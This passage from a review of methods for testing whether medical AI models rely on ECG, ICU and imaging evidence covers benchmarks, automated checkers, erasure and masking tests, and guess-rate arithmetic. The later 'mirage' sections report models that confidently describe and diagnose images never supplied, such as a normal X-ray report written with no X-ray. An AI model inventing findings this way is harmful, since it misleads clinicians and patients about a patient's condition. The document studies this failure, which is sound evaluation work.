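For ECG-R1, the score also mixes poor reading of the signal with trouble following the format. Even when given every correct step, the model chose the right final decision only 22.6% of the time, mostly because it kept answering that further findings were required. When the developers allowed only "yes" or "no", its accuracy with all the findings rose to about 90%. So ECG-R1 could hardly have completed more than about a quarter of the chains even if it had located every wave perfectly. This limit doesn't apply to Gemini-3-Flash or Hulu-Med, which used the evidence well when they received it but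 had trouble finding it.

Accuracy on each type of question is therefore more useful than the completion rate. The accuracy figures are also percentages and cover the 73 cases the physicians answered.

| Question | GEM | ECG-R1 | Gemini-3-Flash | Physicians A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion? | 60.4 | 85.2 | 96.2 | 100 and 100 |
| Is the finding present? | 63.7 | 73.1 | 61.0 | 89.6 and 93.4 |
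| Which leads? | 48.8 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 97.6 and 100 |
| Which segment? | 27.5 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 100 and 99.4 |
| Which range? | 26.2 | 29.9 | 36.4 | 95.3 and 100 |
| What is the decision? | 33.0 | 35.7 | 67.0 | 86.8 and 92.3 |

The segment question has four options and the range question five, so guessing would score about 25% and 20% respectively. GEM and ECG-R1, the two models whose explanations are full of intervals in milliseconds, scored close to chance on both questions. They seem to have learned to write such values much better than to find them in the signal. Gemini-3-Flash scored roughly twice the chance rate on the segment question and chose the right range 54.6% of the time on MIMIC-IV-ECG.

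### Taking the ECG away

The developers ran three further tests on GEM, ECG-R1 and Gemini-3-Flash.

The first check removed the answer options for segments and values. A model had to write its own time interval, which counted as correct if its IoU with a correct interval was at least 0.5, or its own value, which had to fall within the correct range. Completion on PTB-XL fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.3% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 6.4% to 5.8% for ECG-R1, so the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the low completion rates. The options may have helped the models a little, because a T wave usually lasts longer than a QRS complex and an option's length could reveal the right answer. Under a more lenient rule, which allows a wrong decision before the last loop, Gemini-3-Flash's completion fell more, from 11.3% to 7.4%.

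In the other two tests, the developers either withheld the ECG or replaced it with one from a patient with a different diagnosis. The accuracy of the first diagnosis fell to between 50% and 56% for all three models, where guessing gives 50%, so the models do rely on the recording for their diagnoses. Without an ECG, for example, ECG-R1 fell from 85.9% to 50.1%.

The depth score measures how far a model gets through the four steps for each finding, on a scale from 0 to 4. With no ECG or the wrong one, the models still kept between 72% and 91% of their depth score. The developers conclude that the models use the ECG to form an overall impression of the diagnosis but get little help from it in locating or measuring waves.

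The problem with this argument is that a model can earn a full point per finding without any ECG. The first of the four steps is to name the criterion to evaluate, which a model can do from textbook knowledge. A rough correction is to subtract each model's accuracy on this step. This assumes that the accuracy is the same with and without an ECG and that the 73 sampled cases are typical.

| Model | Depth with the ECG | Depth without it | Share kept | Share kept after the correction |
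|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 1.34 | 1.03 | 77% | 58% |
| ECG-R1 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 84% | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.08 | 1.88 | 90% | 82% |

Even the corrected shares overstate how little the ECG matters. The second step is a yes-or-no question, so a model that knows every criterion and guesses the answer at random would already have a depth of 1.5, which accounts for most of what the models kept. The figure also combines all the steps, so it can't show whether the lost points came from detecting findings or from locating them.

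The developers' conclusion may still be right, but the scores for each type of question support it better than the depth score does. GEM and ECG-R1 scored near chance on segments and ranges, which is good evidence that the recording contributed almost nothing to those answers. The evidence is weaker for Gemini-3-Flash, which located segments well above chance. But its depth score rose by only 0.20 with the right ECG, while the physicians scored 3.5 and 3.7 for depth on their sample.

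The completion rates in these tests are more damaging. Given another patient's ECG, Gemini-3-Flash still completed 5.35% of the PTB-XL cases, against 6.84% with the right ECG and 2.50% with none. Fewer than a quarter of its completed chains therefore seem to depend on having the right patient's recording. One possible reason is that more than half of the cases are negative. An ECG from someone with a different diagnosis will often lack the finding too, so a model can correctly answer "no" from the wrong ECG. Whatever the reason, the score with the wrong ECG is a better baseline for this benchmark than random answering, which is too low at 0.24%. ECG-R1 scores about three percentage points above its wrong-ECG baseline (6.42% against 3.44%), and GEM scores about two and a half points above its own (4.35% against 1.82%).

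### Auditing the explanations a model learns from

The same kind of check can run before training, on the texts a model will imitate. In *Peak-Detector*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about three billion parameters to find one peak per heartbeat in four kinds of signal and to explain its choices. A program first reduces the signal to a list of its local high and low points, each with a timestamp and a height. The model receives this list instead of the full waveform and picks the heartbeats from it, so every peak it cites is easy to look up.

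A larger language model wrote the training explanations. Li and colleagues used rules to check that, in every explanation, the peaks matched the reference, each timestamp existed in the list, and heights and intervals agreed with the data within a small tolerance. All of them passed. Human reviewers then read 250 explanations per dataset and judged 91.7% accurate and clear, 8.3% vague and none incorrect.

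The larger model could reach a rejection rate of zero fairly easily, because it was given the list of points and the correct peaks and only had to copy the numbers. The trained model has to choose the peaks itself. Li and colleagues gave its explanations 98.1 out of 100 for agreement with the signal, but their published example contains an error that a simple rule would catch. The model lists eleven peaks with heights from 2.30 to 3.20, then a few lines later gives their range as 2.915 to 3.200, which excludes six of them.

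Rules that check numbers also miss errors of interpretation. In the same example, both the trained model and the larger one describe a heart rate of about 62 beats per minute as bradycardia, an abnormally slow rate usually defined as below 60. The intervals behind the heart rate are correct, except for one that is off by a hundredth of a second, but the medical label is wrong. Catching this error requires comparing the rate with the threshold for bradycardia as well as looking up the measured values.

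### Language models as checkers

To avoid the work of writing rules or code for every claim, researchers can give a language model the data and the explanation and ask whether they agree. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 artificial, non-medical series. Each series came with a correct explanation, a wrong one, and one that described the right pattern with numbers changed by up to 15%. Six language models graded each explanation as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

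Their accuracy ranged from 29% for LLaMA-3.1-8B to 72% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 33% for guessing. All six models were better at picking the best of three explanations (41% to 84%) than at writing a correct one (13% to 38%). This comparison somewhat favors judging, because a model can pick the right explanation by luck but can't write one that way. Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that language models can be reliable judges of such explanations, but even the best grader was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

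The explanations with altered numbers matter most for medicine. A change of 15% could turn a normal PR interval of 190 milliseconds into one of 218, which is long enough to be diagnosed as abnormal. Most of the six models were small or old, so stronger models may grade much better, but there is little reason to use a language model to judge an interval that a program can measure. ECG_ReasonEval uses its language model to translate sentences into tests, a task where it has a clear advantage.

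### Errors in the checker

Automatic checkers make mistakes of their own, and a model's score includes them. ECG_ReasonEval confirmed 83% of the findings in cardiologists' notes, so a model that described every ECG as accurately as a cardiologist would score about 83%, not 100%. The checker also accepts some false findings. If it confirms true findings at a rate *t* and false ones at a rate *f*, and a share *s* of a model's findings are true, then:

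observed score = *t* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

Gemini 3.1 Pro's observed score was 65%. If *t* is 0.83 and *f* is assumed to be 0.2, about 71% of its findings would be true. If *f* is 0.3, about 66% would be. Xu and colleagues' test with reversed notes can't determine *f* because it scored whole notes rather than single findings. The correction also assumes that the checker handles a model's sentences as well as a cardiologist's, which may not hold for longer or more unusual claims.

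A checker can find waves reliably and still measure them imprecisely. The pipeline behind *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* found every QRS complex in a test against expert marks, and its scores for P and T waves were 93% or higher. But the test counted the start or end of a wave as correct if it fell within 150 milliseconds of the expert's mark. That tolerance is common for detection but far too loose for measurement, because the normal range of the PR interval is only 80 milliseconds wide. A pipeline could pass this test and still confuse normal intervals with prolonged ones. The physicians' answers are better evidence. Without seeing the pipeline's output, the physicians chose the same range as the pipeline in 93% to 100% of the measurement questions.

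Errors are most dangerous when the model and the checker share them. If the same program supplies both the training values and the answer key, and it measures QRS complexes as slightly too wide, a model that learns this error will be marked correct. CAMEL's test of measured values had this weakness because it used ECGDeli for both. The two projects described here used programs other than FeatureDB, which supplied the measurements for GEM and ECG-R1, so a shared error is less likely. However, two sound programs can place the edge of a wave a few milliseconds apart, and a model trained on one will then lose marks when researchers test it with the other.

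#### Borderline values

A checker that answers only yes or no can reject a note over a few milliseconds. Xu and colleagues describe a kind of failure in which the tool measured a QRS complex at 121 milliseconds, the limit was 120, and the checker rejected a note that no cardiologist would call wrong. At 500 samples per second, samples are 2 milliseconds apart, so the difference was smaller than the gap between two samples.

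*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* avoids the problem by excluding borderline measurements, such as a PR interval of 205 milliseconds, along with noisy recordings and patients who had several conditions at once. This makes the answer key more trustworthy and the test easier. The paper describes the benchmark as a test of minimum competence. A planned extension would bring back borderline cases to see whether models express doubt when they should.

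A checker could also treat values near a limit as undecided. For the claim "prolonged PR interval", it would confirm intervals clearly above 200 ms, reject those clearly below, and mark the rest as too close to call, with a margin based on how far two experts typically disagree about where the waves begin. For a claim with a number, such as "PR interval 212 ms", it could report the error in milliseconds instead of a verdict. A yes-or-no check of the word "prolonged" would fail a model that gives 212 ms for an interval of 198 ms, an error of 14 ms, but pass a model that gives 240 ms for an interval of 320 ms, an error of 80 ms.

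## Removing or editing the evidence to test reliance

Testing whether a model relied on a region or a value requires two kinds of change, one to that evidence and one to something irrelevant. If the model relied on the evidence, only the first should change its answer. Suppose a model reports raised lactate and cites the entry of 4.1 mmol/L at hour 14.5. A researcher lowers that entry to 1.2, and the model withdraws the finding. The model may have relied on the entry, or its answers may shift whenever anything in the record changes. Editing an unrelated temperature reading helps distinguish these possibilities, because an unstable model will often change its answer then too.

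Removing the evidence that the model cited tests whether its answer depends on that evidence. The medical studies below mostly edit the reference evidence instead, which tests whether the answer depends on what it should depend on. Their results are informative about the citation only where the cited evidence matches the reference evidence.

### Sufficiency and necessity

The usual measures come from research on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They adapted two measures from earlier work, both based on the probability that a model gives to its own answer:

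- comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the cited passage
- sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with the cited passage alone

If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.40 without the passage and 0.85 with the passage alone, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness suggests that the passage influenced the answer. A lower sufficiency score is better, because it means the passage alone gives nearly the same result.

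In one experiment, a model judged whether film reviews were positive, and two methods picked out the words that most influenced its judgement. The words chosen by the model's attention weights agreed better with the passages people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for a method called LIME and 0.259 for random words. But removing LIME's words had a larger effect on the model, lowering its probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for the attention weights' words and 0.058 for random words.

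### A test on intensive-care records

CLIR-Bench applies the same idea to intensive-care records. Its questions cover 11 tasks, from finding a reading to forecasting the next one, and each has four options. Nie and colleagues link every question to timestamped reference evidence and a rule for deriving the answer from it, so they can remove or alter that evidence precisely. They use four input settings:

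- **Full record:** the question, the options and all the patient's entries
- **Question only:** the question and the options
- **Evidence only:** the question, the options and the reference evidence
- **Evidence removed:** the full record without the reference evidence

They then compare accuracy between settings:

- sufficiency = accuracy with evidence only − accuracy with the question only
- necessity = accuracy with the full record − accuracy with the evidence removed

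Necessity is the drop in accuracy when the evidence is removed, and it corresponds to ERASER's comprehensiveness. If accuracy is 60% with the full record and 35% without the evidence, necessity is 25 percentage points. Sufficiency uses a different baseline from the ERASER measure of the same name, and here a higher score is better.

Most of the model families that Nie and colleagues compared scored low on both measures. They did not consistently do better when given only the right entries, or consistently do worse without them. Qwen3.5 was an exception on questions that ask for a summary of the patient's course. Its accuracy rose substantially with the evidence alone and dropped without it.

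#### Calculating faithful accuracy

Nie and colleagues also asked models to name their evidence. An answer counts towards faithful accuracy if it is correct and the cited entries match the reference evidence with an F1 of at least 0.5. F1 combines precision (the share of cited entries that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference entries that the model cited):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

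For the earlier question about whether the readings can show that the heart rate went above 126.9, suppose the reference evidence is all nine usable readings. A model that cites only the three above the threshold has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33. Its F1 is exactly 0.5, so it passes. A model that cites all nine along with 30 unrelated entries has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.23, so it fails with an F1 of 0.38. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 10 of those answers also pass the evidence check, its faithful accuracy is 10%.

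Faithful accuracy was much lower than answer accuracy across the model families, which is good evidence that the citations often failed to support correct answers. Despite its name, faithful accuracy doesn't measure reliance.

#### Edits that should change the answer

The most direct test paired two edits, one that changed the decisive entries so that a different option became correct and one that changed entries irrelevant to the answer. Nie and colleagues limited this test to tasks where a rule could safely determine the new answer, which excluded forecasting and treatment decisions. In the table below, the flip rate is measured on the decisive edits and invariance on the irrelevant ones. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives accuracy on the whole benchmark.

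| Model family | Flip rate | Invariance | Accuracy with the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.94 | about 25 | 25.7 and 26.6 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.12 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| ITFormer | 0.31 | about 25 | 23.6 and 25.2 |
| Forecasting models (Time-LLM, AutoTime) | 1.14 | about 25 | 24.6 and 24.5 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that the models don't reliably base their answers on the patient's data. That is probably right for these models, but the last column already showed it, since guessing among four options scores 25% and none of these families did much better. A model that can't find the lowest systolic pressure in the original record won't find it in the edited one either, so its flip rate will be low whatever the reason for its failure. Necessity has the same problem, since a model that scores 25% with the full record will score about the same when the evidence is removed.

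The flip rates therefore provide little evidence about models that can do the task. The four families with published flip rates don't include GPT-5.4 mini, which had the highest accuracy on the benchmark at 50.2%, or the strongest models of late 2026.

The two measures, flip rate and invariance, are also hard to interpret because the CLIR-Bench paper does not define them or specify whether an answer had to be correct to count. If they counted all changed and unchanged answers, the models would have changed about 1% of their answers after decisive edits and about 75% after irrelevant ones, which is hard to believe. Perhaps both measures count only correct answers. If so, a model that always picked the same option would have a flip rate of 0% and an invariance of about 25%, close to the results for three of the model families. Qwen3.6's lower invariance would fit a less stable model. In a separate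 test, it switched answers in 32.2% of cases when Nie and colleagues removed other readings but kept the reference evidence.

A more informative test would report flips only for questions that a model first answered correctly, and only for models well above chance.

#### Editing a whole recording

*Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) sets a requirement of this kind for models that read continuous recordings. To raise a heart rate from 60 to 90 beats per minute, it speeds up the ECG, the pulse signal and the arterial pressure by the same factor of 1.5, because a patient has only one heart rate. To pass, a model must have a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) clearly above 70% on the edited recordings, which a guessing model can't achieve. Sham edits must change fewer than 5% of its decisions, and neutral edits fewer than 10%.

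Speeding up an ECG recording changes more than the heart rate. At 1.5 times the original speed, a PR interval of 240 milliseconds becomes 160, which removes the first-degree block. The QRS complex also shrinks by a third, whereas in a real patient it hardly narrows as the heart speeds up. A model that changes its answer could be reacting to any of these differences. *Compared to What?* (2026) raises the same objection to edited text, arguing that changing a patient's gender in a prompt also changes the statistics of the surrounding words, so the effect of gender alone has no unique definition.

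### Erasing a lesion from an image

Edited images have this problem too. One way to address it is to make a second edit that resembles the first in everything except the lesion. Gurram (2026) did this in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models* with colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds, brain MRI scans and a mixed set of CT and MRI scans. Models answered questions such as "Is there a polyp?" about several versions of each image. A program called LaMa made the edits by filling the chosen area with tissue that matched its surroundings.

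| View | Edit | Right answer | Shortcut or failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Present | The model can't find the lesion at all |
| Target erased | Fills in the lesion and a 5-pixel margin | Absent | The answer doesn't depend on the lesion |
| Random site | Fills in the same shape elsewhere | Present | "Edited images have no lesion" |
| Same-site ring | Fills in a ring of equal area, starting 2 pixels outside the lesion | Present | "An edit in this place means no lesion" |
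| Natural lesion-free | None | Absent | The model answers "absent" only when it notices an edit |

The main score, the evidence sensitivity gap, is the share of erased images on which the model denies the lesion or refers the case to a doctor, minus the same share for the random-site images. A program that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

The main test had 219 cases with a lesion and 288 without. Gurram ran nine leading commercial models on October 31, 2026, along with several open ones. He also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased and control images.

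| Model | Correct when the lesion is visible | Claims a lesion after erasure | Claims a lesion on lesion-free images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
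| Qwen3.5-4B (MedScope-4B before training) | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4% | 5.5% | 24.7% | 0.146 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows why the control is necessary. It claimed the fewest erased lesions, but only because it rarely reported a lesion that was there.

A rule applied to a model's outputs afterwards, such as referring every uncertain case, also can't create sensitivity that the outputs lack. Gurram proves that such a rule can't raise the gap above the total variation distance between the model's outputs on erased images and on control images. This distance is the largest difference in any one event's probability between the two sets of outputs. None of the 270 rules he tried passed his test on both halves of the validation data.

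#### Was the lesion really gone?

Gurram concludes that leading models often answer from the question instead of the pixels, but his figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Gemini 4 Argon claimed a lesion on 41.1% of the erased images and 9.0% of the lesion-free ones, and the other commercial models show the same pattern. If the question alone were producing these claims, they should be about as common in both groups, so something in the erased images probably still suggests a lesion. The two groups also contain different mixes of image types, which could account for some of the difference.

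Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images Gurram had edited, read 32 images of each kind except the ring. They could barely distinguish edited images from unedited ones. They called the finding present in 58 of 64 readings of the random-site images, 35 of 64 readings of the erased images and 23 of 64 readings of the lesion-free images. If "cannot tell" counts as a referral, their evidence sensitivity gap is (58 − 35) ÷ 64, or about 0.36, which is within the range of the nine commercial models (0.27 to 0.47). Since the physicians did look at the images, a gap of 0.3 is weak evidence that a model ignores the image. However, the sample was small, and both readers had only a year of experience.

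The models also tended to report a lesion where the physicians still saw one. The commercial models reported the finding 82% of the time on 13 erased images where the physicians' majority verdict was that it was present, and 26% of the time on the ten where neither physician reported it.

The evidence that the commercial models don't always rely on the lesion is strongest in colonoscopy, where a polyp is compact and easy to remove. In the main test, the commercial models found 96% of 83 polyps in the original images, and still reported a polyp 45% of the time after the polyps were erased. MedScope-4B did so 1% of the time. The physicians reported a polyp in three of 12 readings of erased images, compared with two of 12 readings of lesion-free images. Many of the commercial models' correct answers on the originals therefore probably didn't depend on seeing the polyp, although the physicians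 checked only six of the 83 erasures.

The physicians reported the finding in nine of 12 readings of erased chest X-rays and seven of 12 readings of lesion-free ones, so Claude Opus 5.5's gap of −0.05 on chest X-rays can't be taken at face value.

#### Reacting to the edit

Erasure can also make a model look more sensitive to evidence than it is. Gurram trained one version of his model on erased images without control edits. He then used TELEA, an editing program unfamiliar to the model, to alter healthy tissue and leave the lesion intact. The model reported 43.2% of these visible lesions as absent, apparently because it had learned that edited images have no lesion. A version also trained on control edits reported 16.0% as absent.

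Commercial models can react to edits too. When TELEA replaced LaMa as the erasing method in a set of 125 cases, the share of erased images in which Gemini 4 Argon still claimed a lesion fell from 32.8% to 8.8%. But the model also denied more of the intact lesions in the control images (roughly 35%, up from 14%), so the gap between its claim rates on control and erased images hardly changed (0.536 with LaMa and 0.560 with TELEA). Gurram attributes the drop in claims to the smooth patches that TELEA leaves behind.

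The ring edit tests for a subtler shortcut, in which a model reacts to an edit where it expects the lesion. An early version of MedScope-4B denied 86.7% of lesions after LaMa erased them, but only 7.7% after a ring edit and 4.2% after a random-site edit. When Gurram restored the lesion's original pixels to the erased image, the model denied 7.0%, and when he erased half of the lesion, it denied 19.6%. Its answers therefore closely tracked the presence of the lesion. Gurram used the ring edit only on his own model and its untrained base, so there is no same-site control for the commercial models.

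Sensitivity to one kind of lesion may not carry over to another. MedScope-4B missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax in a separate set of X-rays. Its first stage of training had included only four images positive for pneumothorax. A version retrained on more cases detected 53 of 100.

### Redundant evidence

Better editing can't solve the problem of redundant evidence. A finding often has more support than the model cites, and the remaining support can keep the answer the same after the cited evidence is removed.

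Suppose two models are asked whether a patient's lactate exceeded 4.0 mmol/L in the first 24 hours. The record has two readings above that limit, 4.1 at hour 14.5 and 4.3 at hour 18. The first model reads the entries in order, stops at 4.1, answers "yes" and cites that entry, so its citation is truthful. The second answers "yes" because the patient has septic shock, then cites the first high reading it finds.

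| What the model receives | Model that reads | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Yes | Yes |
| Record without the cited entry | Yes | Yes |
| Record without both high entries | No | Yes |
| Cited entry only | Yes | Yes |
| Question only | Can't tell | Yes |

Removing the cited entry doesn't change either model's answer, because the one that reads continues to 4.3. If the correct answer, "yes", scores 1 and anything else scores 0, necessity is 1 − 1 = 0 for both models, so the truthful citation looks unused. Sufficiency as Nie and colleagues define it separates them, with 1 − 0 = 1 for the model that reads and 1 − 1 = 0 for the one that guesses. ERASER's version of sufficiency would not separate them, because it compares the cited entry with the full record, and both models answer "yes" to each.

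Removing both high entries together also distinguishes the two models, but it requires a complete list of the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues note that the passages people mark are usually enough to justify an answer but don't always include everything that supports it. For some of their datasets, they had annotators mark all the evidence.

Even the full table can't always show whether a model relies on the evidence it cites. A third model might rely on the reading of 4.3 but cite the 4.1, and it would give the same answers as the truthful model in all five rows.

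ECGs repeat much of their information across beats and leads. If every beat has a prolonged PR interval, erasing the cited segment from 3.12 to 3.36 seconds leaves the prolonged interval in all the other beats, and the same beat is still visible in the other leads.

#### Findings visible in several places

The experiment that blacked out radiologists' boxes shows the same problem in X-rays. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* includes a simple classifier that receives only the X-ray and no question text, so its answers must come from the image. It judged whether findings were present more accurately than any of the vision-language models, yet covering the marked region changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. A low rate of change therefore doesn't mean that a model ignored the image. The classifier may have used other signs of the disease, or features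 that tend to accompany it.

The experiment also covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest. Covering this area changed 9.6% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, while covering the marked region changed 29.8%, so the marked region clearly mattered more. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 13.5% and 17.5%, so most of the effect may have come from covering part of the lungs, regardless of which part.

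But the mirrored area isn't always irrelevant. Pulmonary edema, or fluid within the lungs, usually affects both sides, and for this finding the control changed between a third and 58% of the vision-language models' correct answers. When the finding is an enlarged heart, the mask may reveal the measurement it is supposed to hide, because a black rectangle drawn tightly around the heart is as wide as the heart. Covering the heart changed 3.0% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers on this finding, but 48.0% of Gemma-4-26B's.

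Some X-rays had several boxes for the same finding, and the experiment covered only one at a time, so at least one other marked region stayed visible in 176 of the 452 cases. This could have hidden some reliance, but it doesn't explain Qwen3-VL-32B's low rate, which was even lower in the cases with a single box.

#### Measuring weaker support

Removing redundant evidence may leave a model's answer unchanged but with less support, so it helps to measure how strongly the model favours that answer. In *When Evidence Vanishes*, Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, on a logarithmic scale. They mask the part of a retinal image that a question asks about and compare the drop in the margin with the drop after a random mask of the same size.

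They then used two methods to train a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to imitate a larger one. After ordinary training, masking the relevant region lowered the margin by 0.786 more than the random mask did, which reduced the odds of the right answer by an extra factor of about 2.2. After training that also rewarded a drop when the evidence was missing, the difference was 2.023, or a factor of about 7.6. Accuracy on the original images differed by only 0.11 percentage points, so it would barely have distinguished the two models. However, the second model had trained on masks over the relevant region and not on random ones. It may have partly learned that a mask in that place means the finding is absent, which is the shortcut that Gurram's ring tests for.

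### Erasing the model's own box

In one of Gurram's experimental systems, the model claims a finding and draws a box around the evidence, then a verifier erases the contents of the box and queries the model again. The model withdrew about 80% of its claims after this edit and kept about 95% after a control edit elsewhere, so most of the boxed claims did depend on what was inside the box.

Erasing the evidence worked only for claims that came with a box, and the model rarely drew a box when its claim was false. The verifier therefore couldn't check most of the false claims, which are the ones a doctor would most want checked.

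## When a model guesses correctly

Suppose a model can read 30% of a set of four-option cases, always answers those correctly, and picks at random for the rest. Out of 100 cases, it gets 30 right by reading and, on average, 17.5 by luck (a quarter of the other 70). It scores 47.5%, and about 37% of its correct answers are guesses.

Requiring a correct box as well as a correct answer rules out some lucky guesses. Suppose the model boxes the right region whenever it reads the image, and otherwise boxes the place where the disease usually appears, which is right in 40% of the guessed cases. If the guessed answer and the guessed box are independent, both are right in 7 of the 70 guessed cases (70 × 0.25 × 0.40). The model then gets both right in 37 of the 100 cases, and 7 of those 37, about a fifth, are still lucky guesses.

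The true share may well be higher, because the same typical case makes both guesses right. A patient with a common disease in its common place rewards a model that guesses the usual diagnosis and boxes the usual spot. Suppose half of the guessed cases are typical in this way:

| Guessed cases | Diagnosis right | Box right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 typical | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| 35 unusual | 10% | 10% | 1% |
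| All 70 | 25% | 40% | 14.5% |

The averages are the same as before, but both guesses are now right in about 10 cases instead of 7, and luck accounts for a quarter of the 40 cases that pass. In the worst case, every correct guess comes with a correct box, so the box requirement removes none of them and the share stays at 37%.

Based on the table, one remedy is to score the unusual cases separately. If the model also reads 30% of those, about 2% of its passes on them are lucky guesses, compared with 40% on the typical cases.

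The calculation can also run backwards, from a score to the share of cases that the model read:

share read = (score − guess rate) ÷ (1 − guess rate)

With a score of 47.5% and a guess rate of 25%, the model read 30% of the cases. But the guess rate is 25% only if the model picks at random. If the wording of the questions lets it guess 40% of them correctly, the same score means that it read only 12.5% of the cases, and 74% of its correct answers are guesses. So evaluators have to measure the guess rate, and the obvious way is to ask the questions without the images or time series.

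### Answering without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images they never supplied, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows. They call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image without expressing doubt. The mirage rate is the share of responses that, as judged by GPT-5, neither said that the image was missing nor showed uncertainty. This rate averaged over 60% for every leading model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. When they added a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models reached 90% to 100%.

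In one example, GPT-5 received no X-ray but wrote a normal chest X-ray report that ruled out a pleural effusion and a pneumothorax. Mirages often included disease, too. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times per image type, using five types, including chest X-rays and ECGs, and a prompt that falsely listed one attachment. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered "normal" answers and refusals combined, and some, such as a heart attack, would need immediate treatment. The false attachment line makes this a harsh test, but a model would receive a similar prompt if an upload failed.

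Newer models still rarely point out that an image is missing. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which covers science in general, tested 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with and without the images. Only 9.2% of the responses without images explicitly noted that one was missing. The models answered 21.0% of the questions correctly without the images and 35.5% with them.

A model may still give a default diagnosis when only the evidence in an image is hidden. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers masked the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model still diagnosed 88% of them, usually as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt asked for a description first, it declined to diagnose 72%.

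#### The mirage score

To measure how much of a model's accuracy survives without images, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Across six benchmarks, the four models tested had average scores of about 70% to 80%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. The table below uses counts from the same study for two of the medical benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM (exam-style cases) and MicroVQA (microscopy).

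| Model | Benchmark | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MicroVQA | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |

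Asadi and colleagues claim that for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy that images provided. The results for Gemini-3-Pro contradict this. Its accuracy without images was 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM and 32.1% on MicroVQA, and images added 39.9 and 36.7 percentage points, respectively. Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate of the three models and gained the most from images.

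A mirage score can be higher than the share of correct answers that are guesses. The invented model has a mirage score of 53% (25 ÷ 47.5), but guesses make up only 37% of its correct answers, because the score also counts cases that the model read but would have guessed correctly without the image. A perfect reader that guesses at random without the image would still have a mirage score of 25% on four-option questions and 50% on yes-or-no questions. Guesses would make up about half of Gemini-2.5-Pro's correct answers on MedXpertQA-MM but only about 17% of Gemini-3-Pro's, by the formula for the share read. "Guess" is too harsh a word for some of these answers, because a written case history can contain enough information to reach the diagnosis.

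The guess rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the images. On chest X-ray questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, average accuracy rose from 31% without the images to 67% with them. On ReXVQA, a larger set of chest X-ray questions, it rose only from 61% to 74%. On MedXpertQA-MM it rose just two points, from 41% to 43%, whereas Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on the same benchmark doubled. The five models had to keep their answers short, which may have limited their use of the images. GPT-5.5 contributed little to the averages because it usually returned nothing when the image was missing.

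Some models lose accuracy without the input. In the ECG tests described earlier, the diagnostic accuracy of GEM, ECG-R1 and Gemini-3-Flash fell to about chance when researchers withheld the recording.

#### A model that never sees an X-ray

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model with three billion parameters on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers, without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, it beat the leading vision-language models and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

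This model can't take images, so the questions and options must contain patterns that reveal many of the answers. That is strong evidence against the benchmark but weaker evidence about other models, which may not have learned those patterns and could have answered the same questions by reading the X-rays.

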